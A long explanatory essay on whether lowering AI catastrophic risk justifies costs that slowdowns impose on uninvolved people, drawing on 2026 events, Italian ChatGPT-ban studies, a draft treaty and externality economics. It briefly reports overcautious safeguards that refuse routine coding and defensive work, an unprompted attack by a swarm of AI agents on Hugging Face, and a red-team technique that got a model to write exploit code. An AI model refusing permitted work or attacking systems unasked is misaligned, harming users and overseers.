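# The costs of AI restrictions to uninvolved people, and whether lower catastrophic risk justifies them

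## The question and the argument in outline

An AI restriction is a rule, agreement or company decision that stops, delays or limits the training, release or use of artificial intelligence systems. People who favour such restrictions usually want to prevent a catastrophe. The restrictions also have costs, some of which fall on people who don't build AI and never agreed to give anything up for anyone's safety. Does a lower risk of catastrophe justify putting those costs on them?

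Suppose a fifty-year-old woman has a cancer that existing drugs can hold back for about three years. At full speed, AI-assisted research would produce a better drug in two and a half years. But governments and companies slow AI development, the drug takes four years to arrive, and she dies before then. She designed no AI system, owned no shares in an AI laboratory and had no vote on the slowdown. This case is invented, but some people do die shortly before a cure is found. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that medicine learned to cure just a few years later. Amodei heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, but his essay asks the industry to slow down.

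How many people are in her position depends on whether AI will deliver cures, which we can only forecast. Tristan Harris notes in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* that cancer kills almost 10 million people a year. If AI can cure it, he says, then anyone who slows AI is in effect letting people die. People who want to go faster call these deaths an "invisible graveyard". Harris doubts that AI can deliver the cure. If he is right, the patient would lose much less from a slowdown than she fears.

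### Kinds of restriction

"Slowdown" is a loose word for several measures, and they burden different people.

- A training pause stops work on new or more capable models for a time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, by its own account at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).
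- A cap on computing power forbids training runs above a set number of operations.
- A withheld release keeps a finished model from the public, though its developer may go on using it internally.
- Limits on who may use a capability leave a model on sale but open its skills in, say, hacking or virology only to vetted users.
- Limits on research restrict the work that leads to later models. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new advanced model help build its successors, as Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reported.
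- Export controls bar the sale of advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to certain countries.

A law can also use computing power to trigger other duties without capping it. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to require independent safety tests for models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, if the developer also passes a threshold of revenue or research spending. The government could then block or delay a dangerous release (Quartz, 2026). Any such rule must specify which computing counts. *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan) adds the computing used for later modifications of a model to that of the original training run.

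These measures affect patients differently. An export control may seriously harm a hospital in the target country but not one in the exporting country. Withholding a release deprives outside researchers of a tool that already exists, whereas limiting research delays tools whose uses nobody can yet name. The Townhall opinion piece *If Whoever Wins AI Wins* (2026) objects that the political debate lumps everything together as "AI", and counts 1,614 medical devices with AI that the US regulator had authorised by June 2026. The objection has some merit, but most current proposals target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and would not affect an approved heart-attack detector. Restricting frontier models could still affect medicine, since the same piece cites the use of one in the search for new antibiotics.

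### Who bears the costs, and what counts as a catastrophe

The companies that build frontier models create the risk, along with their staff and investors. Other people choose to use AI, including programmers, subscribers and small firms that build products on another company's model. A third group does neither. A cancer patient may never have used a chatbot, and the same may be true of a farmer whose income AI would have raised but whose country has no AI industry.

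An uninvolved person, called the "innocent party" in the debate, is someone who neither creates the AI risk nor decides on the restriction. Most users also fit this definition, but their complaint is somewhat weaker than the patient's because they chose to rely on the product and their payments help finance its development. An involuntary cost is a loss that a restriction imposes on someone who has not agreed to bear it.

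Economists use a related term, externality, for a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no say in the activity causing it and that the activity's price does not reflect. The delay of a cure can be an externality of restricting AI, just as the danger a careless laboratory creates for its neighbours is an externality of developing it. Calling an effect an externality therefore does not establish which side owes the other anything.

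How much the patient loses depends on the baseline, the situation against which a policy's effects are measured. The slowdown shortens her life compared with a world where AI advances at full speed, but she loses nothing compared with a world where nobody builds advanced AI.

Catastrophic risk here means the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity or permanently disables civilisation, with extinction as the extreme case. Companies and legislators often use the phrase more loosely. Anthropic's proposal to Congress, as summarised by Quartz, applies it to biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up the development of AI. Some of these could cause a catastrophe in the strict sense, but many cyberattacks would not. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet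 with a persistent network of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be grave, and it is a good reason for precautions, but it would fall far short of the losses on which the main argument for restriction depends.

### The argument in five premises

That argument, the scale argument, is that restrictions are justified because the catastrophe they avert is so much larger than the costs they impose. It needs five premises.

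1. Without the restriction there is a real chance of catastrophe.
2. The restriction lowers that chance.
3. The expected harm averted far exceeds the cost to uninvolved people.
4. When that is so, imposing the cost without consent is permissible, as accepted burdens such as airport security show.
5. No lighter measure would do as well.

If all five hold, the restriction is justified even though the patient never agreed to it. Someone who rejects one of them may still favour the restriction for another reason, such as that companies have no right to endanger bystanders.

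An opponent can deny premise 1 by arguing that the danger is imaginary, or that it is no worse than the upheavals earlier technologies caused. The essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* makes the second argument: people alive today may lose the world they grew up in, as their ancestors did, and get material progress in exchange. Some estimates from inside the industry point the other way. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the odds that AI will kill all humans within a decade above 10%, and Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These are personal judgements by people close to the work. They can't be checked against past cases, and the gap between 10% and 70% suggests that they do little to settle how large the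 danger is.

Premise 2 fails if unrestricted rivals build the same dangerous system a little later, or if the companies waste the time they gain. Amodei accepts that they must use the time well. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his four proposed uses: better day-to-day operations, such as monitoring and the isolation of models under test; alignment, the work of making models act as people intend; interpretability, the study of what happens inside models; and testing.

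For premise 3 some arithmetic helps. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a restriction costs *C* lives and a catastrophe would cost *L* lives, the restriction breaks even when it lowers the probability of catastrophe by *C*/*L*. This fraction is the break-even risk reduction, the smallest fall in the probability of catastrophe at which a restriction saves as much, in expectation, as it costs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a delay costs one million lives and that the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive. Then

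*C*/*L* = 1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1/8,000,

or 0.0125 percentage points. A count in years of life would give a different figure, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out a much fuller version for people now alive. But the example explains why supporters of restriction feel they can concede large costs and still win.

Opponents of premise 3 reply that delay does far more harm than supporters admit, that it adds almost no safety, or that the catastrophe would be less bad than it looks. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* makes the last of these replies. It argues that if AI systems replaced humanity, this would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but the loss would not be astronomical because intelligence from Earth could still spread across the universe. Other opponents reach a smaller total by taking a person-affecting view, on which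 only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we choose, count morally. That total leaves out the generations a catastrophe would prevent but still includes the eight billion people alive.

Premise 4 is a moral claim, and no forecast can establish it. It relies on aggregation, which means adding up different people's gains and losses to decide what to do. An opponent denies that benefits to others can justify letting one person die, however many people benefit, and adds that an airport search delays a traveller by minutes, while a late cure may mean that a patient dies. In moral philosophy, an act that goes against a person's right is a rights infringement, and it is a violation only if it is also unjustified. Threshold deontology is the view that rights may be overridden only when enough is at stake. A threshold deontologist could therefore accept premise 4 for extinction and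 reject it for a wave of cyberattacks. Whether the patient has a right to the faster cure at all is a separate question.

Premise 5 introduces proportionality, the requirement that a measure serve its aim, be no stricter than necessary, and not impose burdens that outweigh its benefits. The opponent argues that a lighter measure would protect people equally well, such as tightening safeguards on a few hazardous capabilities without slowing anything else.

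### Why the question became practical in 2026

Proposals to pause AI go back at least to 2023. Amodei thinks they made little sense then, because researchers could have learned little about controlling strong models from the weak ones that existed. In September 2026 he called for a slower pace himself, though not for a halt to training. By then AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, known as recursive self-improvement, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. His plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each frontier company, coordination on standards and pace among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He argued that an "extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly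 reduce the risk.

Kaitlyn Huamani (2026) gathered the replies for the Associated Press in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that progress should be slower than it could be, since safety work has significant costs, and said that "pacing will be well worth this cost". In the remarks Huamani quotes, he did not say who would bear it. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he also expected research to continue as before while companies withheld new capabilities from the public. The burden of such a slowdown would fall mainly on users. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished.

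President Trump denied premise 1 outright, calling the warnings "a hoax", and invoked the race with China by saying "whoever wins with AI wins". The Week also quotes the magazine *National Review*, which suspected early movers of wanting regulation that would entrench them. Their motives don't affect whether the premises are true, but they are a reason to give less weight to the executives' testimony for premise 1. In an analysis on the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, Ed Zitron of EZ Primary Research challenged premise 2. He complained that nobody had explained what "slowdown" means and warned that companies that stopped training would be exposed to Chinese rivals. Alexander Voica of the British AI company Synthesia feared that rushed regulation could backfire.

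Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disputed premise 5, saying that every laboratory already has the responsibility, the incentive and the legal liability to train its models safely at its own pace. Huamani reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, thought market forces suffice without new laws. Both were answering a worry about competition, but neither remark explains why a company that slows down alone would not lose its customers to one that does not. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (Thayer, 2026) proposes a different alternative, which is to shift AI from improving itself to curing cancer. If that worked, the patient would keep her drug and the most worrying line of research would still slow.

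Townhall argued directly that restrictions harm patients by delaying diagnoses and keeping tools out of reach. Both camps paid much less attention to premise 4. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, came closest to an argument from consent when he accused the two leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives", but he was objecting to the risk from AI rather than to restrictions on it.

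By the end of November the companies had moved from writing essays to taking measures. Anthropic delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models, Global News reported. Its 14-day wait before a new model helps build successors is well short of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legislation to limit the speed of self-improvement and for continued export controls on China, but called an outright stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable". On the same day OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, may become relative to people. Meanwhile, Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly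 accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). A patient may therefore see research move faster than in 2025 even under the restrictions, so she can measure her loss only against the still faster pace that the companies might have kept without them.

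## What AI restrictions cost people who have no part in AI development

Nobody has yet measured how much a slowdown of frontier research harms patients. Economists have measured what happened when Italy lost access to an AI product for a month in 2023. The evidence on later cases consists of company statements, users' complaints and a lawsuit. The rest is prediction, and many of the predictions come from people with money at stake. The scale argument needs an estimate of the harm a restriction does, so it matters a good deal which kind of evidence the estimate is based on.

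### Measured: Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ruled that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses. The service returned on 28 April, after OpenAI had added age checks and let users object to the use of their data in training. The ban was unrelated to catastrophic risk, and the ChatGPT of 2023 was far weaker than current models. But the ban came without warning and did not apply in neighbouring countries, which makes it a natural experiment, an event that divides people into affected and unaffected groups much as random assignment would.

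Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared Italians with users in Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it. Their method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change in Italy and subtracts the change elsewhere. Leaving out the corrections for weekdays and for separate trends in the two groups, they estimated

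*Y*ᵢₜ = *βD*ᵢₜ + *α*ᵢ + *λ*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

*Y* is 1 if user *i* produced something on day *t* and 0 otherwise, and *D* is 1 for Italians once the ban had begun. *β* is the effect of the ban, *α* accounts for lasting differences between users, *λ* accounts for differences between days, and *ε* is the remaining noise.

On an average day about 23% of users produced something. The ban raised that share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Italians became less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or task). The chance fell by 0.45 points from an average of 1.42%, or by almost a third. Less experienced users (those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later) were about 2 points more likely to produce something without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that beginners had been losing time to ChatGPT's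 confidently worded mistakes, but say that it may simply have distracted them. The benefit peaked two days into the working week and then shrank.

These effects are probably small partly because people had alternatives. Searches for tools that disguise a user's location jumped after the ban, and rival chatbots and GitHub's own coding assistant stayed available. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore suggest reading their estimates as a lower bound.

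Eight working days is also a short time in software. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's ChatGPT ban to four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4%, measured by new projects, code contributions and proposed changes. Developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. When ChatGPT returned, knowledge sharing, such as reviews of other people's code, rose by 9.6%.

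The two studies disagree about beginners. In Bonabi and colleagues' data, beginners gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT. That study covered a longer period, which probably explains part of the disagreement, since the beginners' advantage in Kreitmeir and Raschky was already fading within the week. Different measures and comparison countries may explain some of the rest. The longer study is the better guide to the cost of a lasting restriction, but even a month of data is weak evidence about the effects over years, when people could find substitutes or fall further behind.

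The ban also affected the stock market. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) sorted listed companies by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or assist, and matched the Italian ones with similar firms elsewhere in Europe. During the month-long ban, the more exposed Italian companies performed around 9% worse than the less exposed ones. Small and newly founded firms were hit harder, which fits the idea that ChatGPT had been helping them catch up with bigger competitors. The more exposed companies' shares did not recover notably in the two months after the service returned, perhaps because investors expected more trouble from regulators.

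The 9% is a gap between two sets of companies, not a loss to Italy. The value of the Italian market as a whole did not change significantly. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that large listed companies may have gained a little because the ban held back small rivals. If so, part of the 9% reflects value that moved from some owners to others.

In a later journal article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared financial analysts based in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same company, so that news about the company could not explain differences between them. The analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban, and forecasts became less accurate. The bid–ask spread, the gap between the prices at which an investor can buy and sell a share, widened. Anyone who traded Italian shares that month therefore tended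 to pay a little more, including savers who had never opened ChatGPT. Of the Italian results, this comes closest to a measured cost for people who are uninvolved in the full sense.

### Documented but not measured: the loss of Fable 5

In a more recent case, Anthropic released the frontier model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June the US government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using Fable 5 and its more capable sibling, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic had no way to verify its users' nationality, and the company switched off both models worldwide. Americans also lost access, although the order did not target them.

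The outage lasted 19 days. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most customers could still use the older Opus 4.8 and lost only what Fable 5 did better. Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their own software had a harder time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that they might have to install controls on any system that automatically passed requests to a restricted model, and that this requirement could also cover use by their foreign employees.

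Some subscribers had upgraded specifically to use Fable 5. According to *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, by the Vietnamese outlet VTC News, Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had bought or upgraded a plan between 9 and 14 June, but some American customers were still waiting for their money. Customers in the European Union had more success getting refunds because EU law lets them cancel a digital service within 14 days without giving a reason.

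When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, subscribers could use at most half their weekly allowance on it. After that they paid $10 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $50 per million that it produced, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Extends Claude Fable 5 Access To July 19 Amid User Backlash* reported. The government was only partly responsible for these terms, as Anthropic had indicated that it would make the model a permanent part of subscriptions once it had enough computing capacity.

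The model also came back with a new filter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block that technique. It does so in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic conceded that the classifier also catches harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Many users had already found the earlier safeguards too broad, as the company acknowledged in its response to the government's order in June, which Awesome Capital (2026) reposted.

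The most striking figures on how much work such false alarms disrupt come from tests by the group BridgeMind, reported in IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. The model's debugging score fell from 86.2 before the outage to 25.9 after it, and its score for reorganising code fell from 73.6 to 38.4. Nobody has independently verified these numbers, and a benchmark may trigger a filter far more often than ordinary work does.

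Safeguards against cyberattacks may also block people who defend computer systems, because defenders look for the same vulnerabilities as attackers. Anthropic expects its safeguards to allow some routine, low-risk defensive work, but neither Anthropic nor BridgeMind counts how many defenders the safeguards block. Biologists would have the same problem if a filter against biological weapons also blocked ordinary work on pathogens. A vaccine researcher whose request was refused might lose an afternoon if another model would help, or a whole project if none would.

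Economists could study the June outage as they studied Italy's, but it would be harder because Anthropic cut off every country at once, leaving no unaffected country for comparison. They would have to compare heavy users of Fable 5 with light users, who probably differ in many other ways.

### Alleged: the subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the complaint rests on antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree not to compete. If the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, subscribers now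 get less for their money.

The plaintiffs date most of the agreement to 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly welcomed Amodei's essay. They say it began in July, when senior employees of several laboratories signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

The plaintiffs do not object to safety measures as such. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not oppose the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, or even for an exemption from antitrust law. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety.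 The plaintiffs thus accept much of premise 1 but object to who is making the decision. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", in a passage quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

Amodei anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one. That reply may hurt OpenAI in court, but a judge would still have to decide whether praising a rival's essay amounts to an agreement. The subscribers would also have to show how good their services would otherwise have become, which will be difficult while at least one defendant, Anthropic, is developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before. The companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request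 for comment, and no ruling in the case seems to have been reported since. The loss to subscribers is still an allegation, and press accounts of the complaint do not give an amount.

### Predicted: smaller firms and their customers

Smaller AI companies fear that a freeze would keep today's leading companies ahead. David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, and estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, a story by the US broadcaster NPR, reports his prediction that the owner of the strongest model would dominate the market under an industry-wide freeze. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, makes the same complaint about a "blanket, privately coordinated slowdown". Perplexity, another AI company, recommends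 scepticism whenever a firm asks for regulation that protects its position.

All three would profit if the leaders faced more competition. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission (the US competition and consumer regulator), agrees with them, and the story mentions no such stake for him. He expects that firms that can no longer compete on quality would have to sell themselves to a leader or close.

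Whether they are right depends on how the restriction is designed. A freeze on everyone would keep Bellamy's institute six months behind, but a pause on only the most capable models would give it time to catch up. The Italian study gives some independent support to the worry about small firms, but the firms it covered were losing a tool they used, whereas Cohere and Perplexity worry about the products they sell.

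These companies develop AI themselves, and some may be building systems that were at the frontier six months ago. Their customers have a better claim to being uninvolved. If a freeze left only two or three suppliers, a small accounting firm might pay more for a worse service, although it had no part in creating the risk or choosing the restrictions. None of the critics in the NPR story estimates how much more such customers would pay.

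### Predicted: patients

Mika Newton runs a company that assembles patients' medical records from different hospitals and clinics. In *Why a slowdown on AI could cost patients their lives* (2026), he argues that a slowdown would harm medicine to guard against a danger that may never materialise. He cites an estimate by Johns Hopkins University researchers that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 795,000 Americans a year, and calls this toll "the baseline a slowdown would protect".

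That number is the total harm from diagnostic errors. A slowdown is responsible only for the part that faster AI would have prevented during the delay, and Newton does not say how large that part is. His examples do show that AI can help. Hospitals used a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, to monitor 590,736 patients. Mortality was 18.7% lower among flagged patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. This was not a randomised comparison, and staff may react faster to some patients than to others, so the software may not account for the entire difference. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammogram reading with or without AI. Reading with AI found 29% more cancers without more false alarms and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial is much stronger evidence, although we cannot infer from the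 additional cancers found how many lives AI saves.

Neither tool is a frontier model, so most current proposals would allow both to keep running. Newton partly concedes this when he asks advocates of a slowdown to specify whether they mean only frontier models and, if so, to write an exemption for medicine. He also acknowledges that nurses have protested against monitoring tools with faulty alerts, and that some hospitals were right to scale theirs back.

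The Townhall opinion piece that complained about lumping all AI together also argues that alarming talk about frontier AI could cause harm indirectly, by frightening patients, doctors and investors away from safe medical tools even if no law restricted them. The column, which discloses no interests of its author, cites a paper estimating that wider use of AI could save American healthcare roughly $200 billion to $360 billion a year. Those savings would come from hospitals adopting AI more widely, which a pause in frontier AI development would not necessarily prevent.

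The larger loss would come from delaying treatments that only more capable models could discover, such as the hypothetical patient's cancer drug. Estimates of deaths from such delays rest on assumptions about how fast AI would deliver cures, not on data from an actual slowdown.

### A treaty that could last for decades

The restrictions so far have lasted days or weeks. A much longer one appears in a draft treaty of November 2025 by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they think that superintelligence built with anything like current methods could well end in human extinction. Under their treaty, which the United States and China would lead:

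- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be free.
- Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.
- Governments would forbid research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.
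- Countries that broke the rules or stayed outside could face export controls and sanctions, and members could go further to disrupt a dangerous project.

The treaty's upper limit on training would be 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the 10²⁵ at which Anthropic's proposal to Congress would only require safety tests. Some models already in use exceeded this limit in training, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would allow for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

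Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but think the limit on computing would fail without it. Better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. An ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would therefore take

10²⁴ / 3ᵗ

operations after *t* years. After five years that is about 4 × 10²¹, which is already too small for the treaty to monitor. Eventually a dangerous model could be trained on home computers, and governments would have to watch those as well.

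The halt would last until the danger had passed, "potentially decades". Conditions for ending it might include several years of proven success in alignment research and a settled consensus that the methods work. Scher and colleagues concede that a shorter pause, such as five years, might reduce the risk substantially, but they fear it would not be enough.

They acknowledge that the world would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would take losses. They also admit that authoritarian governments could abuse the monitoring, though they think uncontrolled superintelligence would concentrate power far more. They are "hopeful" that the research ban can have "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", even if it must be fairly broad within the field.

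That hope seems too optimistic if collateral damage includes discoveries that never happen. A hospital could keep its mammography software, and chemists could still build a specialised model for designing drugs. But if the next cancer drug depended on a more capable general model, a patient who needed it would have to wait, and would never receive it if the halt lasted several decades. Scher and colleagues do not estimate how many people this would affect. Citizens of most countries would also have little influence over the decision, because the treaty's governing council would begin with only the United States and China as members.

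The table lists the costs by who would bear them.

| Who bears the cost | How large it is | Can it be reversed? | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers in Italy, 2023 | No clear overall effect over four working days; 6.4% lower productivity over the longer study | Largely, once access returned | Measured. Kreitmeir and Raschky and Bonabi and colleagues disagree about beginners |
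| Owners of Italian companies exposed to AI | Around 9% worse than less exposed companies | No notable recovery within two months | Measured, but only as a gap between companies; no significant change in the whole market |
| People trading Italian shares | Wider gap between buying and selling prices | Past trading costs are gone | Measured by Bertomeu and colleagues |
| Subscribers to Fable 5, 2026 | 19 days without the model | Access yes; refunds only for some | Dates well documented, value of the loss unmeasured |
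| Legitimate users whom safeguards refuse | Unknown | Often, if another model can help | Anthropic admits more false alarms; BridgeMind's scores are unverified |
| Paying subscribers in the lawsuit | No sum in press accounts | Yes, with money | Alleged |
| Smaller AI firms and their customers | Unknown; some firms might close | Hard once a firm has closed | Predicted, mostly by competitors of the leaders |
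| Patients | Unknown; late diagnoses and early deaths | Deaths cannot | Predicted. Trials show that existing tools help, not what a frontier slowdown costs |
| The general public under the draft treaty | Decades without more capable general AI | The halt can end, but the lost years cannot return | Conceded by Scher and colleagues, without an estimate |

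## Externalities that run in both directions

A patient who would lose a treatment because of an AI slowdown has no contract with an AI company, and neither do most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill. Economists have two classic accounts of how to handle a deal that affects outsiders like these. Arthur Pigou wanted the party causing the harm to pay for it. Ronald Coase replied that preventing harm to one side always harms the other, so a regulator must choose between harms.

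### Pigou's tax and Coase's reply

Pigou, in *The Economics of Welfare*, considers a person A who sells a service to B and also affects others. Sometimes the effect is bad and A pays nothing for it, as when a factory spoils a residential street, or a landowner breeds game and rabbits overrun the neighbour's fields. Pigou calls this an "uncharged disservice". A ignores these losses and so produces more than is good for everyone taken together. A tax equal to the loss would correct this. The effect can also be good, as when a lamp at a private door lights the street. A cannot charge the passers-by and so produces too little, which the state can correct with a subsidy, or "bounty".

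Unrestricted AI fits the first half of this account because the price of a chatbot subscription covers computing and salaries but not the risk to people who never bought one. In Pigou's view, the developer should bear the cost of that risk.

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argues that it is wrong to ask only how to restrain whoever causes a harm, because restraining them harms them too. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbs the doctor next door. If a court silences the machines, it protects the doctor by harming the confectioner. The court has to decide whether more doctoring is worth less confectionery, and knowing who made the noise does not answer that. Similarly, leaving AI unrestricted exposes bystanders to a risk they did not choose, and restricting it takes benefits from bystanders, sometimes the same people, who did not choose that either.

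Coase also showed that if bargaining cost nothing, the same amount of harm would occur whoever was liable. Suppose a rancher's third steer would trample $3 worth of a farmer's crops. If the rancher is liable, he pays $3 in damages for keeping it. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 not to keep it, which he gives up if he refuses. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him. But bargaining does cost something, and with AI it is hopeless, because a developer cannot negotiate with eight billion people and most future cancer patients don't know they will be ill. The outcome therefore depends on the rule governments choose.

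Coase did not think that the rule should always make the injurer pay. In one of his examples a railway runs two trains a day, which provide services worth $250 a year at a cost of $100, and their sparks burn $120 worth of crops. If the railway had to compensate farmers, they would no longer mind planting beside the track. The fire damage would double and the railway would close. Without liability the farmers abandon some land that would have yielded $160, but the labour and equipment they free produce $150 elsewhere. The railway's yearly contribution is then

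250 − 100 − 120 − 160 + 150 = $20

so in this case society does better if the railway runs and pays nothing.

The example works because farmers can avoid the harm cheaply. That is partly true of cyberattacks. A hospital can update its software and keep backups, and it might be less likely to do so if developers had to pay for every breach. But nobody can move away from a catastrophe that kills most of humanity, so Coase's case against charging the source of a harm is weak for the worst AI risks. He is still right that restrictions also harm people. He asked policymakers to compare the total effects of each arrangement in all spheres of life, and accepted that such comparisons ultimately raise moral questions.

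### A project worth $10 billion

Suppose an AI project would yield $10 billion of benefit after ordinary costs, all of which goes to the developer and its customers. It also has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost other people $20 trillion. The expected external cost is

0.001 × $20 trillion = $20 billion

The project is therefore expected to do $10 billion more harm than good. A correct tax would be $20 billion, which the developer could not pay even if it charged customers the full value of the product to them. It would cancel the project, and users would lose the product just as they would under a ban.

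Most taxes are less drastic. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that a corrective tax normally raises the price and reduces the quantity sold, and that if the government sets it too low, some of the external cost stays unpriced. A tax also gives the developer a reason to make the project safer. If $4 billion of safety work cut the chance of disaster to 0.02%, the tax would fall to $4 billion. The developer would then spend $8 billion for $10 billion of benefit and would go ahead, whereas a flat ban would still stop the project.

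The ban and the tax both depend on the estimate of risk. If the true probability was 0.01% from the start, the expected external cost was $2 billion, and a ban or a $20 billion tax would lose $8 billion of value. AI researchers' forecasts of catastrophe differ by much more than the errors that would reverse the answer here.

The restriction makes AI users worse off, but if the estimate is right, their complaint is weak, because they would pay at most $10 billion for something that imposes $20 billion of risk on other people. They are like people who buy a cheap solvent from a factory that dumps its waste in a river. When the law makes the factory clean up, the price rises and some of them stop buying. They lose something, but the old price left out the harm to people downstream.

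Coase could object that saying a polluter makes others bear its costs assumes that the people downstream had a right to clean water. It does, and economics cannot establish that right. But the law recognises something like it for deadly risks. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if a neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, the neighbour owes you compensation even if he was careful. Weil wants courts to treat the development of frontier AI the same way.

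Some users have a stronger complaint than others. A company that built its software around a model while the model was legal and freely sold may lose money it spent in good faith. That loss is a reason to give the company notice and time to adjust, but it does not entitle the company to keep buying at a price that leaves out the danger to others.

### Benefits that nobody pays for

The $10 billion included only what the developer and its customers would gain. Pigou listed things that benefit outsiders who don't pay for them, including lighthouses and forests. He ended with scientific research, which he thought was the most important. He observed that many discoveries can be neither patented nor kept secret, so the inventor's extra reward soon passes to the public as lower prices.

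The woman with cancer could gain this way. A drug company might pay for an AI service to help develop a drug, then recover some of the money from patients while its patent lasts. But the drug may be worth far more to her than its price. Other laboratories will learn from it, and later patients will buy cheap copies. The AI developer isn't paid for most of these benefits, so it leaves them out of its own calculation.

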